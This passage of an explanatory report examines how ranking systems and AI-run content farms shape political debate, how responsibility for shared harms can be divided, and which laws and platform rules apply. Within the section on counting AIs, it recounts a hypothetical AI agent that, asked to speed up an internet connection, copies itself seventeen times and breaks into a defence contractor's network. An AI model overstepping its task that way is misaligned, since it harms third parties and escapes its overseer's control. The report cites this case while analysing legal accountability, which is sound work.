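The experiment measures a difference of 10 points, although ranking is responsible for 30. Creators have no reason to change their style for 1% of their audience, so running the experiment for longer would not help. More participants would only make the 10-point estimate more precise.

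Users also pass ranked posts on to friends in the other group, as they did in Twitter's long-running comparison.

Experiments on individuals can also overstate an effect. A chronological feed rewards creators who post constantly, because the newest post is always on top. If everyone switched to one, creators might flood it with low-quality posts, and the benefit would be smaller than in an experiment on 1% of users.

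So the Meta experiments and the one by Gauthier and colleagues do not rule out a large effect through creators, but they are not evidence for one. The 20 points in the example are invented, and nobody has measured the real figure. Budak and colleagues acknowledge that the growth of social media as a news source could make news producers more sensational or partisan.

### A simulation of Italian Twitter

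Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, tried to estimate effects on a whole debate with a model. They used data on Italian Twitter from 2018 to 2022 and divided accounts into "leaders" (politicians, parties and news outlets) and the users who retweeted them. For each user and leader, the model predicts next month's retweets in three parts:

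expected retweets = posts the user views × share of those posts that come from the leader × chance that the user retweets one

The ranking system affects the middle part by showing users more from leaders whom similar users retweeted. To simulate a chronological feed, the researchers showed each user only leaders whom that user had retweeted the month before, in proportion to how often each leader posted. Someone who had retweeted one newspaper nine times and another once would see equal amounts of both if the two papers posted equally often.

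The researchers simulated each month 10,000 times. With everyone on the chronological feed, the results were:

- Users made 1.5 fewer retweets a month on average, although retweets rose in about a third of the simulations.
- Each user's attention spread more evenly, by an amount equal to about one extra leader out of the 75 to 90 in the data.
- Modularity fell by 0.11. This is a measure of how sharply the leaders divide into camps with separate audiences.

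Modularity fell in every simulation when all users had the chronological feed, and in 86% of simulations when only a randomly chosen 10% had it. Showing everyone short videos that warn about manipulation techniques changed modularity by only 0.001. Pisani and colleagues conclude that changing what people see affects the structure of a debate more than changing how they respond.

The model tracked the real data fairly well. The correlation between simulated and actual monthly values was 0.86 for retweets and 0.85 for the spread of attention, but only 0.61 for modularity, which had the most striking result. Matching past months under Twitter's ranking also does not prove that the model is accurate for a feed most of these users did not have.

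The model also holds the leaders' posting fixed. In the earlier example, it can total the effects of the 10 points from selection across a whole network, but it leaves out the 20 points from what creators learn to produce. Users in the model also cannot start retweeting a new leader, so it leaves out changes in whom people follow, which Gauthier and colleagues think explain their results.

Some of the fall in modularity probably follows from the model's design. The model represents ranking as a tendency to show people what similar users like, so removing ranking should weaken the division between camps. The data cover only the most active users, between about 7,400 and 9,400 a month. Modularity describes who retweets whom, so it could fall without any change in people's opinions.

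### How to measure the aggregate effect

Budak and colleagues think the question of how social media affects society overall is "probably unanswerable", as it is for television, because nobody can observe the same society without the medium. The effect of one feature or payment scheme is easier to measure, if the experiment changes creators' incentives as well as users' feeds.

A platform could randomly choose regions or language communities and switch ranking off for everyone in them. After several months, local creators would have adjusted, and comparing these groups with the others could reveal all 30 points in the example. Creators with audiences elsewhere would adjust less. If they responded half as strongly, the comparison would show 20 points.

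Such an experiment needs far more people than one that assigns individuals, because people in the same region resemble each other and experience the same local events. Statisticians divide the sample by a correction factor:

correction factor = 1 + (people surveyed per region − 1) × similarity within regions

With 10,000 people in each of 40 regions and a similarity of just 0.01, the factor is about 101. The 400,000 answers give about as much information as 4,000 from an experiment on individuals. Adding regions helps much more than surveying more people in each.

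Researchers could use changes in creator payments to isolate how payments affect what creators learn to produce. A platform that planned to stop paying for engagement could do so country by country, in random order. If hostile posts fell from 30% to 22% where payments had stopped and from 30% to 28% where they continued, the estimated effect would be 6 percentage points, since the other 2 would have happened anyway. Spreading the changes over a year would make researchers less likely to mistake the effect of an election or a war for that of the payments. They would also have to survey people in the same countries to find out whether opinions moved.

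Removing a whole network creates a natural experiment, in which researchers can compare people who saw many of its posts with similar people who saw few, before and after the removal. When the far-right platform Parler went offline after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, its users moved to similar sites, and researchers found no discernible change in overall consumption of fringe content. But Parler's users had chosen it, whereas many people who see a content farm's posts have never heard of the farm and might not look for a replacement.

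Competing farms might also replace any network that is removed. And if the effect comes from many networks combined, removing one will change very little. To measure the effect, a platform would have to remove many networks at once, in some randomly chosen countries before others, and share its records of who had seen their posts.

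## Who is responsible when no single agent made the difference?

If hundreds of content farms together make a country's political debate more hostile, each owner may correctly claim that the debate would have been just as hostile without their farm. Whether this is a good excuse depends on what "responsible" means. A person is causally responsible if their action helped cause the outcome, morally responsible if they deserve blame for it, and legally responsible if a court can make them pay or stop. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern discuss a child who pokes at a gun's trigger out of curiosity and kills his father. The child is causally responsible for the death but not morally responsible.

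### Would it have happened anyway?

Courts often begin by asking whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's action. Suppose 700 content farms are active and 600 are enough to turn a debate hostile. If any one of them had been inactive, the other 699 would still have turned the debate hostile. By this test, none of them caused the harm, although the debate would have stayed civil if no farms had existed.

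Legal theorists have a different test for such cases, called NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set"). Under this test, a farm is a cause if it belongs to some group of contributors that would have been enough to cause the harm with it but not without it. Any farm plus 599 others is such a group, so all 700 farms are causes. But the result can only be yes or no, and it would be the same for a farm that had caused the harm alone.

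Chockler and Halpern replace the yes or no with a number:

degree of responsibility = 1/(*k* + 1)

Here *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on this agent. If a candidate wins 11–0, five voters have to switch before any one of the remaining six votes decides the result, so each voter scores 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six who voted for the winner scores 1. In the farm example, 100 other farms would have to stop before one farm made the difference, so each farm scores 1/101.

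The 700 farms' scores add up to about 6.9 rather than 1, so they are not shares of a whole. If only 600 farms had been active, each would have scored 1. A farm owner can therefore lower every farm's score by persuading more people to start farms, as the man who sold courses in Sri Lanka did.

Suppose the farms reach hardly anyone unless a platform's ranking algorithm promotes their posts, so switching the algorithm off would also have kept the debate civil. The platform then scores 1, and each farm still scores 1/101. That order seems reasonable, but the score depends only on the size of the smallest set of changes and, as *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) points out, not on how many such sets exist. In an example from *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021), players 1 and 3 are responsible for an outcome as a pair, and so are players 2 and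 3. All three players score 1/2, although player 3 belongs to both pairs.

### Dividing the harm between the platform and the farms

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides the harm among the agents. Each agent's share is the harm its arrival would add if the agents arrived one at a time, averaged over all possible orders of arrival.

With 700 farms and one platform, there are 701 places in the order. The platform's arrival sets off the harm only if at least 600 farms have already arrived, so it must be in one of the last 101 places. Its share is 101/701, or about 14%. If the harm instead grew in proportion to the number of farms, the platform would on average arrive when half of them were there, so its share would be one half.

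| How the harm depends on the farms | Platform's share | Share of each farm |
|---|---|---|
| One active farm is enough | 99.9% | 0.0002% |
| Harm grows in proportion to the number of farms | 50% | 0.07% |
| At least 600 farms are needed | 14.4% | 0.12% |
| All 700 farms are needed | 0.14% | 0.14% |

In every row, switching off the ranking would have prevented all the harm. The platform's share varies so much because it depends on how easily the farms could replace one another. If one farm is enough, any of the other 699 could take its place, but nothing could replace the platform.

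Which row applies depends on the political effect. An election has a threshold, because one vote can decide who wins. Affective polarisation probably grows more gradually, but nobody has measured the shape of that growth. In an experiment on X by Piccardi and colleagues, removing 91% of hostile posts changed people's warmth towards the other party by about as much as adding 23% more. If the relationship were proportional, the removal should have had about four times the effect, but the estimates are too uncertain to rule out a proportional relationship.

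Some hostility would also exist without any commercial agents. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) divides responsibility for only the avoidable part of a harm. In its example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction, neither brakes, and they crash. If both had braked, the first would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6, so they would still have crashed with probability 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. The avoidable part is therefore 0.88. The first car's share is 0.64 and the second's is 0.24, because the first was better able to stop.

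### Blame for an effect too small to notice

A farm owner who accepts a causal share of 0.1% might still deny doing anything wrong. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued against this kind of excuse in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined a thousand torturers with one victim each. Each torturer turns a switch a thousand times, and although the victim cannot feel the effect of any single turn, the total pain is severe. Then each torturer instead presses a button that turns every victim's switch once. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse.

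Parfit thought it absurd that the new method would make the torturers innocent. He argued that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people, if the person acting knows this and believes that enough others will do the same. Someone who teaches a class to run anti-migrant pages may well meet both conditions, at least if they see the result as harmful, but a company that does not know its advertisements are paying for the pages does not.

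In "Do I Make a Difference?" (2011), Shelly Kagan argued that the expected consequences of each act are enough to explain why it is wrong. If a butcher orders chickens in crates of 25, most purchases change nothing, but every twenty-fifth one makes the butcher order another crate. A customer who does not know which purchase will trigger an order has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 more deaths, so the expected effect of buying a chicken is one more death. Kagan thought that Parfit's torturers were in a similar position, because at some point one more turn of the switch must make a noticeable difference.

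Julia Nefsky replied the same year that there need not be any such point. "Severe pain" has no sharp boundary, so perhaps no single turn moves the victim into it. She also argued that, even where a trigger exists, the expected harm may be too small to make the act wrong.

The farm example illustrates her second objection. An owner who thinks the number of other active farms is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 999 has a 1 in 1,000 chance of tipping the debate. If the harm is great, that may be a good reason to stop. But an owner who knows there are 700 other farms, give or take ten, has practically no chance of tipping it. Kagan's argument therefore excuses the owners who know most about the trade, while on Parfit's view they are among the most clearly to blame. If each farm instead adds a little to the harm, Kagan's argument works well, because every owner contributes about 1/700 of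 the total.

### Many hands, and who could have stopped them

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the "problem of many hands" in 1980. He was writing about governments, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software in the 1990s. Several companies may build and run a system, so each can blame the others, and she noted that people also tend to blame the computer.

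One response is to blame the group without dividing the blame among its members. Friedenberg and Halpern's *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) credits the philosopher David Cooper with comparing a group to a stew, whose flavour comes from the combination and not in fixed amounts from each ingredient. Friedenberg and Halpern prefer to divide the blame. They begin with an example in which 100 fishermen live by a lake, and all the fish will die if at least ten of them overfish. Each fisherman correctly expects ten others to overfish, and overfishes too. Judged individually, the fishermen have almost no blame, because none could have saved the fish alone.

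Friedenberg and Halpern instead ask what the group could have done together, and at what cost:

group blame = reduction in the probability of harm × (*N* − extra cost)/*N*

The number *N* sets how heavily cost counts. The group is very blameworthy if the fishermen could easily have agreed on fines, but hardly blameworthy if they had no common language. The Shapley value then divides the group's blame among its members. It is the only method that shares out all the blame, does not depend on the members' names, and never reduces a member's blame when they contribute more to the blame of every group.

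Content farms are more like the fishermen without a common language, because their owners live in different countries, hide their identities, and compete with one another. Suppose *N* is 100, and persuading all the owners to stop would reduce the probability of harm by 0.8 at a cost of 95. The farms' blame is then 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04. If the platform could achieve the same reduction by changing its ranking at a cost of 20, its blame would be 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. With the farms as one player and the platform as another, the Shapley value assigns 0.62 of the total blame of 0.64 to the platform and 0.02 to the farms.

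The platform therefore gets 97% of the blame, although its share of the causation was between 14% and 50% in the two main cases above. The figures differ because blame here depends on who could have prevented the harm at low cost. However, the cost of 20 is invented, and a real platform would have to include lost advertising income and the legitimate political posts that a new ranking might bury. The formula also leaves out deception, for which a farm's owner is to blame whatever the platform does.

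### How courts deal with shared harms

Courts can hold several people liable for the same harm. Under joint and several liability, as Friedenberg and Halpern explain, the injured person can recover all the damages from any one of the responsible parties, who may then seek some of the money from the others. An influential American summary of tort law divides damages in two steps, first by causation and then by responsibility. In *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (2016), Ferey and Dehez argue that a weighted Shapley value corresponds to this process. In *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, they also apply the Shapley value to harms that had more causes than necessary.

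There is also an economic argument for this. *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* finds that both the NESS test and the Shapley value give people who cause harm the right incentives, essentially because the victim is fully compensated. If a court asked only whether the harm would have happened without a given farm, none of the 700 farms would pay or have a financial reason to stop.

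The economists van Velthoven and van Wijck distinguish uncertainty about who caused a harm from joint causation, where it may be clear how several causes combined. The best-known legal answer to such uncertainty is market-share liability, which the Supreme Court of California adopted in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell's mother had taken DES, a drug meant to prevent miscarriage, and Sindell later developed a tumour. About 200 companies had made the drug, and she could not find out which had made her mother's pills. By four votes to three, the court allowed her to sue the makers of a substantial share of the DES on the market. Each would pay in proportion to its market share unless it could prove it had not made the pills.

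Richardson dissented in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* because the majority did not require proof that any defendant "caused or even probably caused" the injury. The Supreme Court of California did set limits, deciding in 1985 that a manufacturer's 10% of nationwide DES sales was not a substantial share.

Applied to content farms, market-share liability might use shares of views. A network with 5% of the views of false stories about a subject would pay $50,000 of a $1 million judgment. But a claimant would first need to:

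- show an injury that the law recognises, which a change in other people's opinions usually is not
- show that the posts were unlawful, which many misleading political posts are not
- show that the posts were alike enough to treat views as a measure of risk, as one company's DES was like another's
- bring the owners of a substantial share of the views to court, although investigators often cannot identify them

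Even then, the comparison would be poor, because one of the DES makers presumably supplied the pills Sindell's mother took, whereas perhaps no single farm changed the debate.

Joint nuisance fits better. A nuisance is an unreasonable interference with someone's use of their land or with a public right, such as the right to use a road. In *Thorpe v Brumfitt* (1873), an English judge imagined a hundred people who each leave a wheelbarrow in a passage. One wheelbarrow might inconvenience nobody, but he said none of the hundred could use this as a defence if the barrows together blocked the way. Courts have applied the same reasoning to factories that each release a harmless amount of waste into a river. A court can order each contributor to stop without working out anyone's exact share of the damage.

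To apply nuisance law to content farms, however, courts would have to recognise something like a public right to an unpolluted political debate. They would then have to decide which opinions and exaggerations counted as pollution, a power many people would not want them to have. Some statutes avoid these problems by imposing duties on platforms that apply whether or not anyone can prove an injury.

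### How many agents are there?

The calculations so far assume that someone can count the agents. Suppose that seven people each own 100 of the 700 farms. If one owner stopped, 600 farms would remain and the debate would still turn hostile, but if a second stopped, it would not. Each owner's degree of responsibility is therefore 1/2, compared with 1/101 for each farm. The platform's Shapley value rises from 14% to 25%, because the order now has eight places and the platform makes the difference in the last two.

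Autonomous agents are even harder to count than farms. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical person who lets an AI agent improve a slow internet connection. The agent makes 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model, and uses a group of small open models that later cease to exist. Months later, the FBI arrives because some part of this collection has used a defence contractor's network. The original and its copies could count as one agent, since they began as the same program, or as 18, since each had its own task and memory.

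Arbel and colleagues separate two problems. *Thin identity* means connecting each action to a human who can answer for it. *Thick identity* means telling the agents themselves apart, as units with stable goals, so that a penalty affects the agent that did the harm. They think the law will need both kinds of identity, because people who use AI agents do not review most of what the agents decide. They propose a new kind of company that humans own and AI agents run.

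For the content farms described so far, thin identity would be enough. People chose the topics and collected the money, and the platforms and advertising services that paid them at least knew which accounts the money went to. Thin identity would not be enough for an agent that earned enough to pay for its own servers and kept running after its owner died. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, compare such an agent to a ship with a distant or hidden owner. Under maritime law, a court can arrest the ship itself and sell it to pay for the damage, and they suggest that courts could similarly seize an agent's operating money.

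How much anyone can do also depends on where the agents interact. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, distinguish systems that one organisation controls, shared environments with agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. They expect failures in open environments to appear across whole populations of agents, beyond any one organisation's control. Independent websites are close to an open environment, but Facebook pages and YouTube channels are not, because the company that runs each platform sets the rules and can close accounts.

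### Is accountability mathematically impossible?

Some groups of people and AI agents may be impossible to hold accountable in the usual way, according to a theorem by Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*. They set four conditions for dividing responsibility among individuals:

1. Nobody bears responsibility unless their action changed the probability of the outcome.
2. Nobody's share is larger than the probability with which they could have foreseen the outcome.
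3. At least one share is above some minimum.
4. The shares add up to 100%.

The theorem concerns loops in which people and AI agents react to one another. Tibebu and Shemtaga measure an AI agent's autonomy by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1. One describes how often it acts outside what its human supervisor would approve, and the other how independent its beliefs are from the supervisor's. If *A* is the lowest result among the AI agents in a loop, then nobody in the loop can foresee certain outcomes with a probability above 1 − *A*. By the second condition, *n* members can therefore bear at most *n*(1 − *A*) between them. The shares can add up to 100% only if:

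*A* ≤ 1 − 1/*n*

With an autonomy of 0.7, three members can together bear at most 3 × 0.3 = 90% of the responsibility, which leaves 10% that nobody can bear. More transparency helps only if it makes the agents less autonomous. Without such loops, the theorem does not apply.

The proof also requires that each agent mixes human-aligned behaviour with behaviour of its own, that the loop settles into a single stable state, and that an agent can foresee an outcome if and only if its action affects that outcome. The outcome must also depend only on the agents in the loop.

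A single content farm could form a loop of this kind. Its software posts, the audience reacts, and the owner reads the figures and changes the instructions. But the tone of a national debate depends on many farms in separate loops, and on politicians and journalists outside them. The assumption about foresight also fails in the example with 700 farms, where every owner could predict that the debate would turn hostile, yet no single farm changed the probability of that.

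Like the question of whether the harm would have happened anyway, the first condition would clear all 700 farms, because no single farm made the difference. If the platform's ranking was necessary for the harm and the harm was foreseeable, the platform would bear all the responsibility. If there was no such platform, nobody would bear any, even if people had written every post by hand. This is an old problem about shared harms and does not depend on autonomous AI.

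The second condition is also questionable. Under it, someone who drops a stone from a bridge with a 10% chance of hitting a car, and hits one, could bear at most 10% of the responsibility. Most people would hold that person fully responsible. Tibebu and Shemtaga tested the theorem on 3,000 computer-generated systems. The tests confirm that the formula behaves as the proof predicts, but not that the conditions suit real cases.

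### Comparing the candidates

| Candidate | What they control | What they are likely to know | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Topics, false claims, false identities | Which content earns money | Hard to find, and small as a share of the total |
| Platform | Ranking, payments, account removal | What spreads and which accounts it pays | Also carries legitimate political speech |
| Advertiser | Where its money may go | Often very little | Each company funds a tiny part |
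| Model developer | Training, refusals, terms of use | How customers use a hosted model, in part | Little control over downloaded models |
| Audience | Clicks, shares, comments | Rarely who made a post or why | Millions of people, many of them deceived |

Operators have the weakest excuse for what they publish themselves. Someone who invents a curfew or a British address has deceived people, even if the effect on the national debate is too small to measure. But punishing one operator changes little if others take their place, and lying does not make an operator responsible for everything that hundreds of strangers published.

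Platforms are the strongest candidates for responsibility for the aggregate effect. Only a platform can see the whole pattern and change the incentives for every farm at once, as X did when it cut the weight of replies in its ranking. It also earns money from the attention. How much blame it deserves depends on what its staff knew or should have known. Chockler and Halpern give the example of a doctor whose patient dies from a drug's side effects. The doctor's degree of blame is zero if judged by what the doctor knew, but high if judged by the medical literature the doctor should have read. A company that tested a less harmful ranking and rejected it because engagement fell cannot claim that it didn't know about the harm.

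Advertisers' responsibility also depends largely on what they should have known. Ahmad and colleagues found that most managers did not know their company's advertisements appeared on misinformation sites. Before such findings were public, ignorance was a reasonable excuse for a company that bought advertising through an exchange. It is a weaker excuse now, especially for large companies that could ask for a list of the sites.

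Model developers are further from the harm, but many farms may use the same developer's model. A developer who hosts a model can refuse some uses, as OpenAI's service did with El and Zou's election data. But a rule against political campaigning would not cover a customer who only wants likes. Once people have downloaded an open model, its developer has little control over how they use it.

Readers' clicks make a message profitable, so as a group readers are causally important. Individually, most have seen little of this material and could not have known that a click would help pay for more. A person who shares a story they know to be false is more like an unpaid operator.

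## Which laws and platform rules reach effects that nobody aimed at?

Most rules against political manipulation apply only when someone has done something specific, such as lying, hiding a sponsor or running a network of fake accounts. A political side effect can arise without any of these. Suppose the 700 content farms in the earlier example belong to 700 different people who have never heard of one another. Each runs one Facebook page under their own name, and all of them have noticed that attacks on the same politician pay well. Whether a rule reaches them depends on its trigger, the fact that makes the rule apply.

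| Trigger | Example | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | California's bot law | Bots that deceive people to sell something or win votes | Feeds, advertising auctions, farms that want only views |
| Falsehood | Defamation law, X's rule on corrected posts | Some invented stories | Accurate but hostile posts, ranking, ad delivery |
| Automation | EU AI Act | Deepfakes, undisclosed chatbots | AI scripts read by actors, ranking of ordinary posts |
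| Payment | EU political advertising regulation, creator payment rules | Sponsored messages, farms that live on platform payments | Farms that earn money from their own websites |
| Coordination | Meta's policy on fake networks | Botnets, linked pages and channels | Unconnected operators, the platform's own systems |
| Scale | EU Digital Services Act | Ranking and advertising systems of very large platforms | Small platforms, independent websites |

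### Intent and falsehood

California's bot disclosure law, in force since July 2019, covers accounts whose posts or actions come entirely or almost entirely from software. It forbids using such a bot to mislead a Californian about its artificial identity in order to deceive them about the content of a message, but only if the aim is to encourage a purchase or influence a vote.

A bot that poses as a worried mother, invents vaccine injuries and sells vitamins would break this law because of the sale. If the same bot posts the same stories only to earn advertising money from views, the law probably does not apply, because the reader buys nothing and the owner does not care how anyone votes. The law can therefore miss the political side effects of bots that are meant neither to sell something nor to influence a vote. It also exempts bots that disclose what they are, and does not require platforms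 to find those that don't. It does not cover the 700 owners if they post by hand.

A law against false political statements could apply without proof of purpose, but the First Amendment to the US Constitution leaves little room for one. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals and refused to exclude speech from protection just because it is false. Fraud and defamation remain unlawful, but an invented story about companies fleeing California may not defraud or defame anyone. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two California laws on election deepfakes, one under the First Amendment and the other because it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms.

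A ban on falsehood would also miss much of the material, because the misleading part was often the framing. According to TNW's *A political video network hired real actors to read its AI scripts*, Riddance AI compared 622 transcripts from the ghost-creator network with news coverage and found that most of the underlying claims followed real reporting.

### Suing an American platform

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) bars courts from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post. This protects Facebook from most claims over a farm's posts, but it does not protect the farm's owner. Judges disagree about whether the law also protects a platform's decision to recommend a post.

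The claim in *M.P. v. Meta* (2025) comes close to alleging a political side effect. The daughter of a man killed in the 2015 Charleston church shooting sued Meta, arguing that Facebook's ranking had radicalised the gunman by showing him racist material to keep him engaged. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 barred the claim because arranging other people's posts is part of publishing them. Another appeals court had reached the opposite conclusion in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a case about a ten-year-old who died after TikTok recommended a video of a choking "challenge". It treated the recommendation as TikTok's own speech, which Section 230 does not cover.

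If a recommendation is the platform's own speech, however, the First Amendment may protect it. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a platform exercises protected editorial judgement when it selects and orders posts by its own standards. The majority left open whether this also holds for a feed that responds only to how users behave, as a pure engagement-based ranking would. But Meta also uses surveys and pushes down posts it considers problematic, so it could argue that its ranking expresses a judgement. A plaintiff who overcame both defences would still have to prove who caused a shared harm.

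### Labels for AI-made content

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act regulates how content is made and does not ask why. The parts that matter most here are:

- Chatbots and similar systems must make clear that people are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026.
- Since the same date, anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake has had to disclose it. A deepfake is AI-made image, sound or video that resembles real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic.
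- Professional users must also disclose AI-written text that they publish to inform people on matters of public interest. An exemption applies if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.
- Companies that provide generative AI must mark its output in a form that software can detect. New systems have had to comply since 2 August 2026, and an amendment passed that year gave systems already on the market until 2 December.

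In January 2026, one of the war-news channels that DFRLab investigated falsely reported that a Russian attack had completely destroyed the port of Mykolaiv. The channels did not mention AI, apart from YouTube's automatic label for machine-dubbed sound. Under these duties, a channel that shows viewers in the EU realistic AI footage of such an attack now has to label it.

The ghost-creator videos would more easily avoid a label, since a real actor on camera is not a deepfake. It is unclear whether the rule on written text covers a script read aloud. If it does, Virelox could still try to claim the exemption for human review, because it says that writers and editors work on its videos. The 700 owners could also try to claim the exemption by checking each post before they publish it.

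The AI Act applies to each operator separately, so a regulator would not have to show that the 700 farms were connected. It would still have to find them, and many are outside the EU. A label also does not remove the reward for engagement, so an owner who complies can keep publishing the same attacks.

### Following the money

The EU's regulation on political advertising has applied in full since October 2025. Political advertisements must carry the sponsor's name, and advertisers may target people online only with data collected from them and with their explicit consent. The regulation's definition of political advertising covers messages by or for a political actor, such as a party or candidate, unless they are purely private or purely commercial. It also covers messages "liable and designed to influence" an election, voting behaviour or lawmaking. In both cases, someone normally pays for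 the message, produces it in-house or distributes it as part of a campaign.

An unpaid post can therefore be political advertising if a party's own staff produce it, but a farm works for no party. Its attack on a politician may be liable to influence voters, but its owner designed it to earn money. A share of YouTube's advertising income is not payment for a particular message, because the farm would earn the same from an equally popular video about football. Political content made only for profit therefore probably falls outside the regulation. If an investigator found that someone had paid for a ghost-creator video to influence voters in an EU country, however, the video would have to carry the sponsor's name. Regulators may also infer what a message was designed to do from its wording, timing and audience, so it is less certain that the regulation excludes farms that concentrate on one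 party just before an election.

Google and Meta responded by ending political advertising in the EU. Google said in November 2024 that the definition of political advertising was too broad for it to reliably identify the ads covered, and Meta complained in July 2025 of unworkable requirements and legal uncertainty. As a result, a party in Germany can no longer pay Facebook to show voters its reply to an invented story, but the page that invented the story can still reach them through the feed.

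Platforms also have rules about whom they pay. In July 2025 YouTube renamed its rule against repetitive videos "inauthentic content" and clarified that it covers mass-produced material. A channel that breaks it can lose its share of advertising income, though it may stay online. Because YouTube can judge each channel by its own videos, the rule could apply to thousands of unconnected farms. It works less well against an owner who varies the scripts and hires actors.

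Meta announced a similar measure that month, cutting the reach and payments of Facebook accounts that repeatedly reuse other people's posts. This would have hurt the farms in Veles, which copied American articles. It does little to stop a farm that uses a language model to write a new attack every day, because generating original text now costs almost nothing.

X has narrower rules about which posts and creators it pays. Since October 2023, a post has earned its author nothing once a Community Note, a correction written and rated by users, appears on it. In March 2026, X began suspending creators from its payment scheme for 90 days if they posted AI-made videos of armed conflict without disclosing that they were AI-made, and permanently if they did it again. X can apply both rules without proof of a network. But a note appears only after raters who usually disagree have found it helpful,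 by which time the post may have spread widely. Neither rule affects an accurate post whose only purpose is to make people angry.

### Looking for a network

Meta's policy on *coordinated inauthentic behaviour* covers groups of accounts that work together to manipulate public debate for a strategic goal and rely mainly on fake accounts. The policy suits influence operations, while Meta normally treats deception for money as spam or fraud, under separate rules that can also lead to removal. The 700 owners use their own names and do not work together, so the policy would not apply to them.

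YouTube's removal of the ghost-creator network shows how hard it can be to enforce platform rules even against a real network. YouTube told Semafor that it had removed 20 channels for spam and deceptive practices, and that statement is the only source for the number. The signs of coordination were plain. TNW reports that two of the channels shared 304 segments of script, and that the invented presenters appeared on each other's channels. Riddance had been tracking the network since June 2026, but YouTube acted only after the exposés appeared. The month before, it had removed several other political channels, also after a Semafor story.

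Dozens of TikTok accounts kept circulating clips from the videos after the removal. DFRLab saw a similar pattern on YouTube, where 23 of the 26 war-news channels it examined were still active on 23 March 2026. Some channels became unavailable during the investigation, while new ones with the same signs of AI production appeared.

YouTube does not always remove large AI-made channels, either. Earlier in 2026 it removed or emptied 16 of the channels that the company Kapwing had listed in a report on the most popular ones, according to Digital Camera World's *YouTube gets tough on "AI slop" ruining the party*. Those 16 had a combined 35 million subscribers and 4.7 billion views. Another channel in the Kapwing report, with 2 billion views and an estimated income of $4.25 million a year, still had more than 400 videos online. These channels mostly showed animals, cartoons and religious stories,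 so the removals indicate how YouTube treats mass production in general, not how it treats politics.

Similar content is also becoming weaker evidence of a network. If the 700 owners ask the same language model for a script about the same news, their videos may share phrases and structure even though the owners have never met. A platform that treats similarity as proof of coordination would wrongly remove them all, while one that requires evidence of shared owners, payments or logins would leave them online. TNW reports that YouTube's spam rule has already caught makers of faceless videos who did not use AI.

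### What the Digital Services Act requires

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, applies its strictest rules to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Article 34 requires these platforms to assess, at least once a year, the systemic risks that come from their service's design or use. These risks include "any actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes", as quoted in the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024).

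The assessment must cover the platform's ranking, advertising systems and content moderation, as well as deliberate manipulation through fake or automated accounts. Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks. A platform might change its ranking, its interface or how it selects advertisements, but it must consider the effect on freedom of expression. Outside auditors check compliance every year.

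Neither Article 34 nor Article 35 requires that anyone intended the effect. PPC Land's *Systemic risk* explains that the duty applies to a platform's systems rather than to individual posts. Moderators decide whether a post is illegal, while the two articles concern how ranking, advertising and design combine to spread such posts widely.

This is why the DSA fits the 700 farms better than the other rules. Articles 34 and 35 place no duty on the owners, but they require Facebook to consider the combined effect of all their posts, whether or not the owners know each other. DFRLab suggests that the same articles could apply to the spread of undisclosed AI-made political videos on YouTube. A farm's own website has no such duties because it has far fewer than 45 million users.

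Only the European Commission can enforce these articles, as the law firm Loyens & Loeff explains in *The Commission takes the lead*. It can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Users may also seek compensation for damage caused by a breach, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2024), but a user would struggle to show what damage a more hostile debate had caused them.

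### What the Commission has enforced

By mid-2026 the Commission had imposed two fines under the DSA, and neither concerned political debate. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for breaking transparency rules. X's paid checkmarks misled users about which accounts were verified, its advertising archive was inadequate, and it obstructed researchers' access to public data. The Commission accepted X's proposed remedies in July 2026, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). By September the US government had joined the effort to overturn the fine, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

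The other fine was for a poor risk assessment. The European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes how the Chinese shopping site relied on general information about online retail and did not properly examine whether its own recommender system could spread illegal products. The Commission punished a company for failing to study a side effect of its ranking. But it also had physical evidence of the risk, because a high percentage of the chargers and baby toys that testers bought from Temu failed or posed safety risks. Regulators cannot test the safety of a political debate in a comparable way.

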